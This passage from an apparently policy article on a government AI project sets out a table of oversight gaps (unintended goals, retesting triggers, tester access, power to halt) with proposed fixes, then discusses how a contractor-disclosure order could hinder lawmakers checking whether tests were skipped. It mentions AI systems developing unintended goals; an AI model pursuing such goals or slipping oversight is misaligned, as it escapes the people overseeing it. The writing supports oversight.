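| Higher severity levels | Approve a new matrix and decide who signs | Require consent from outside the executive branch |
| Unintended goals | Add analysis and tests to the standard | Nothing |
| Misuse by commanders | Require analysts to look for it | Ban harmful uses that are now lawful and strengthen protection for whistleblowers |
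| Retesting | Put triggers into policy and contracts | Prevent leaders from waiving them |
| Access for testers | Share models, records and computers | Provide dedicated money and restore the test office's power to approve software test plans |
| Power to stop | Let staff call a temporary halt | Give an independent board binding authority |

People outside the project would also have to be able to find out whether it obeyed the law. On November 20 President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged, according to Crowell & Moring. If companies built the government's model under contract, as Aschenbrenner suggests, the order would make it harder for lawmakers to investigate a skipped test.
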